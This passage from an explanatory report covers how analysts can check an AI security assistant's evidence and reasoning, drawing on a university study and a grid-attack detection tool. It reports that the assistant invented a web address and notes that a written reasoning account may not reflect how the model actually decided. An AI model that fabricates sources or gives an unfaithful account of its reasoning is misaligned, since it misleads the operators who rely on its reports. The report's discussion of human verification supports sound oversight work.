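The screenshots did not explain how the language model had reached its verdict. They showed facts that an analyst could check at their source. An account of the model's reasoning serves a different purpose, and checking it is harder. For the stuck water level, an assistant might offer any of the following:

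| What the assistant shows | What a person can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A log entry for the laptop's command | Whether the entry exists and when the command was sent | Whether the command was authorised |
| A maintenance record | Whether work was planned at that time | Whether the technician sent the command |
| A chart of SHAP values | Whether the calculation is repeatable and matches the model | Whether there was an attack |
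| A written account of the model's reasoning | The facts it cites | Whether the model actually reached its verdict that way |

The South Florida assistant displayed its reasoning steps and the raw results of each lookup, as well as the screenshots. The reasoning steps and lookup results were apparently shown from the start, since the study lists only the screenshots and the new layout as later refinements. If so, showing the reasoning was not enough to persuade analysts to use the assistant. Across all 108 tickets, analysts asked for raw evidence six times and for an explanation of the assistant's method or sources only once. That one question probably exposed the invented web address, so analysts should still be able to ask for explanations.

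An accurate screenshot can still mislead if the search behind it was too narrow. One analyst noticed that the assistant had reported no results because it had searched only one type of log. An assistant should therefore show the search terms, the sources and the period covered along with the result.

If an intruder has falsified the tank level reading at a water plant, even a genuine screenshot of the control room's display will show the wrong number.

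### No results yet from operators of utilities or plants

No published account of a deployment in a utility or plant appears to report whether an AI assistant helped operators make better decisions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes C2E2, a tool that uses language models to help grid operators detect and locate attacks. The department reports 95% accuracy and says that preparing the data now takes a few hours instead of two months. It does not report how operators used the results, whether they noticed errors or how their decisions affected the grid. The next phase of the research is meant to prevent fabricated output.

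*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, proposes a framework for dividing security work between people and AI agents. Staff of the French grid operator RTE contributed to the paper, but it does not report a deployment.

The university results are therefore the closest available evidence, but a wrong decision at a university does not normally stop a physical process. A utility could begin with a similar read-only assistant. Before giving it any control over equipment, the utility could have independent staff reinvestigate a random sample of its tickets, including those closed as benign, to see whether operators were catching its errors.
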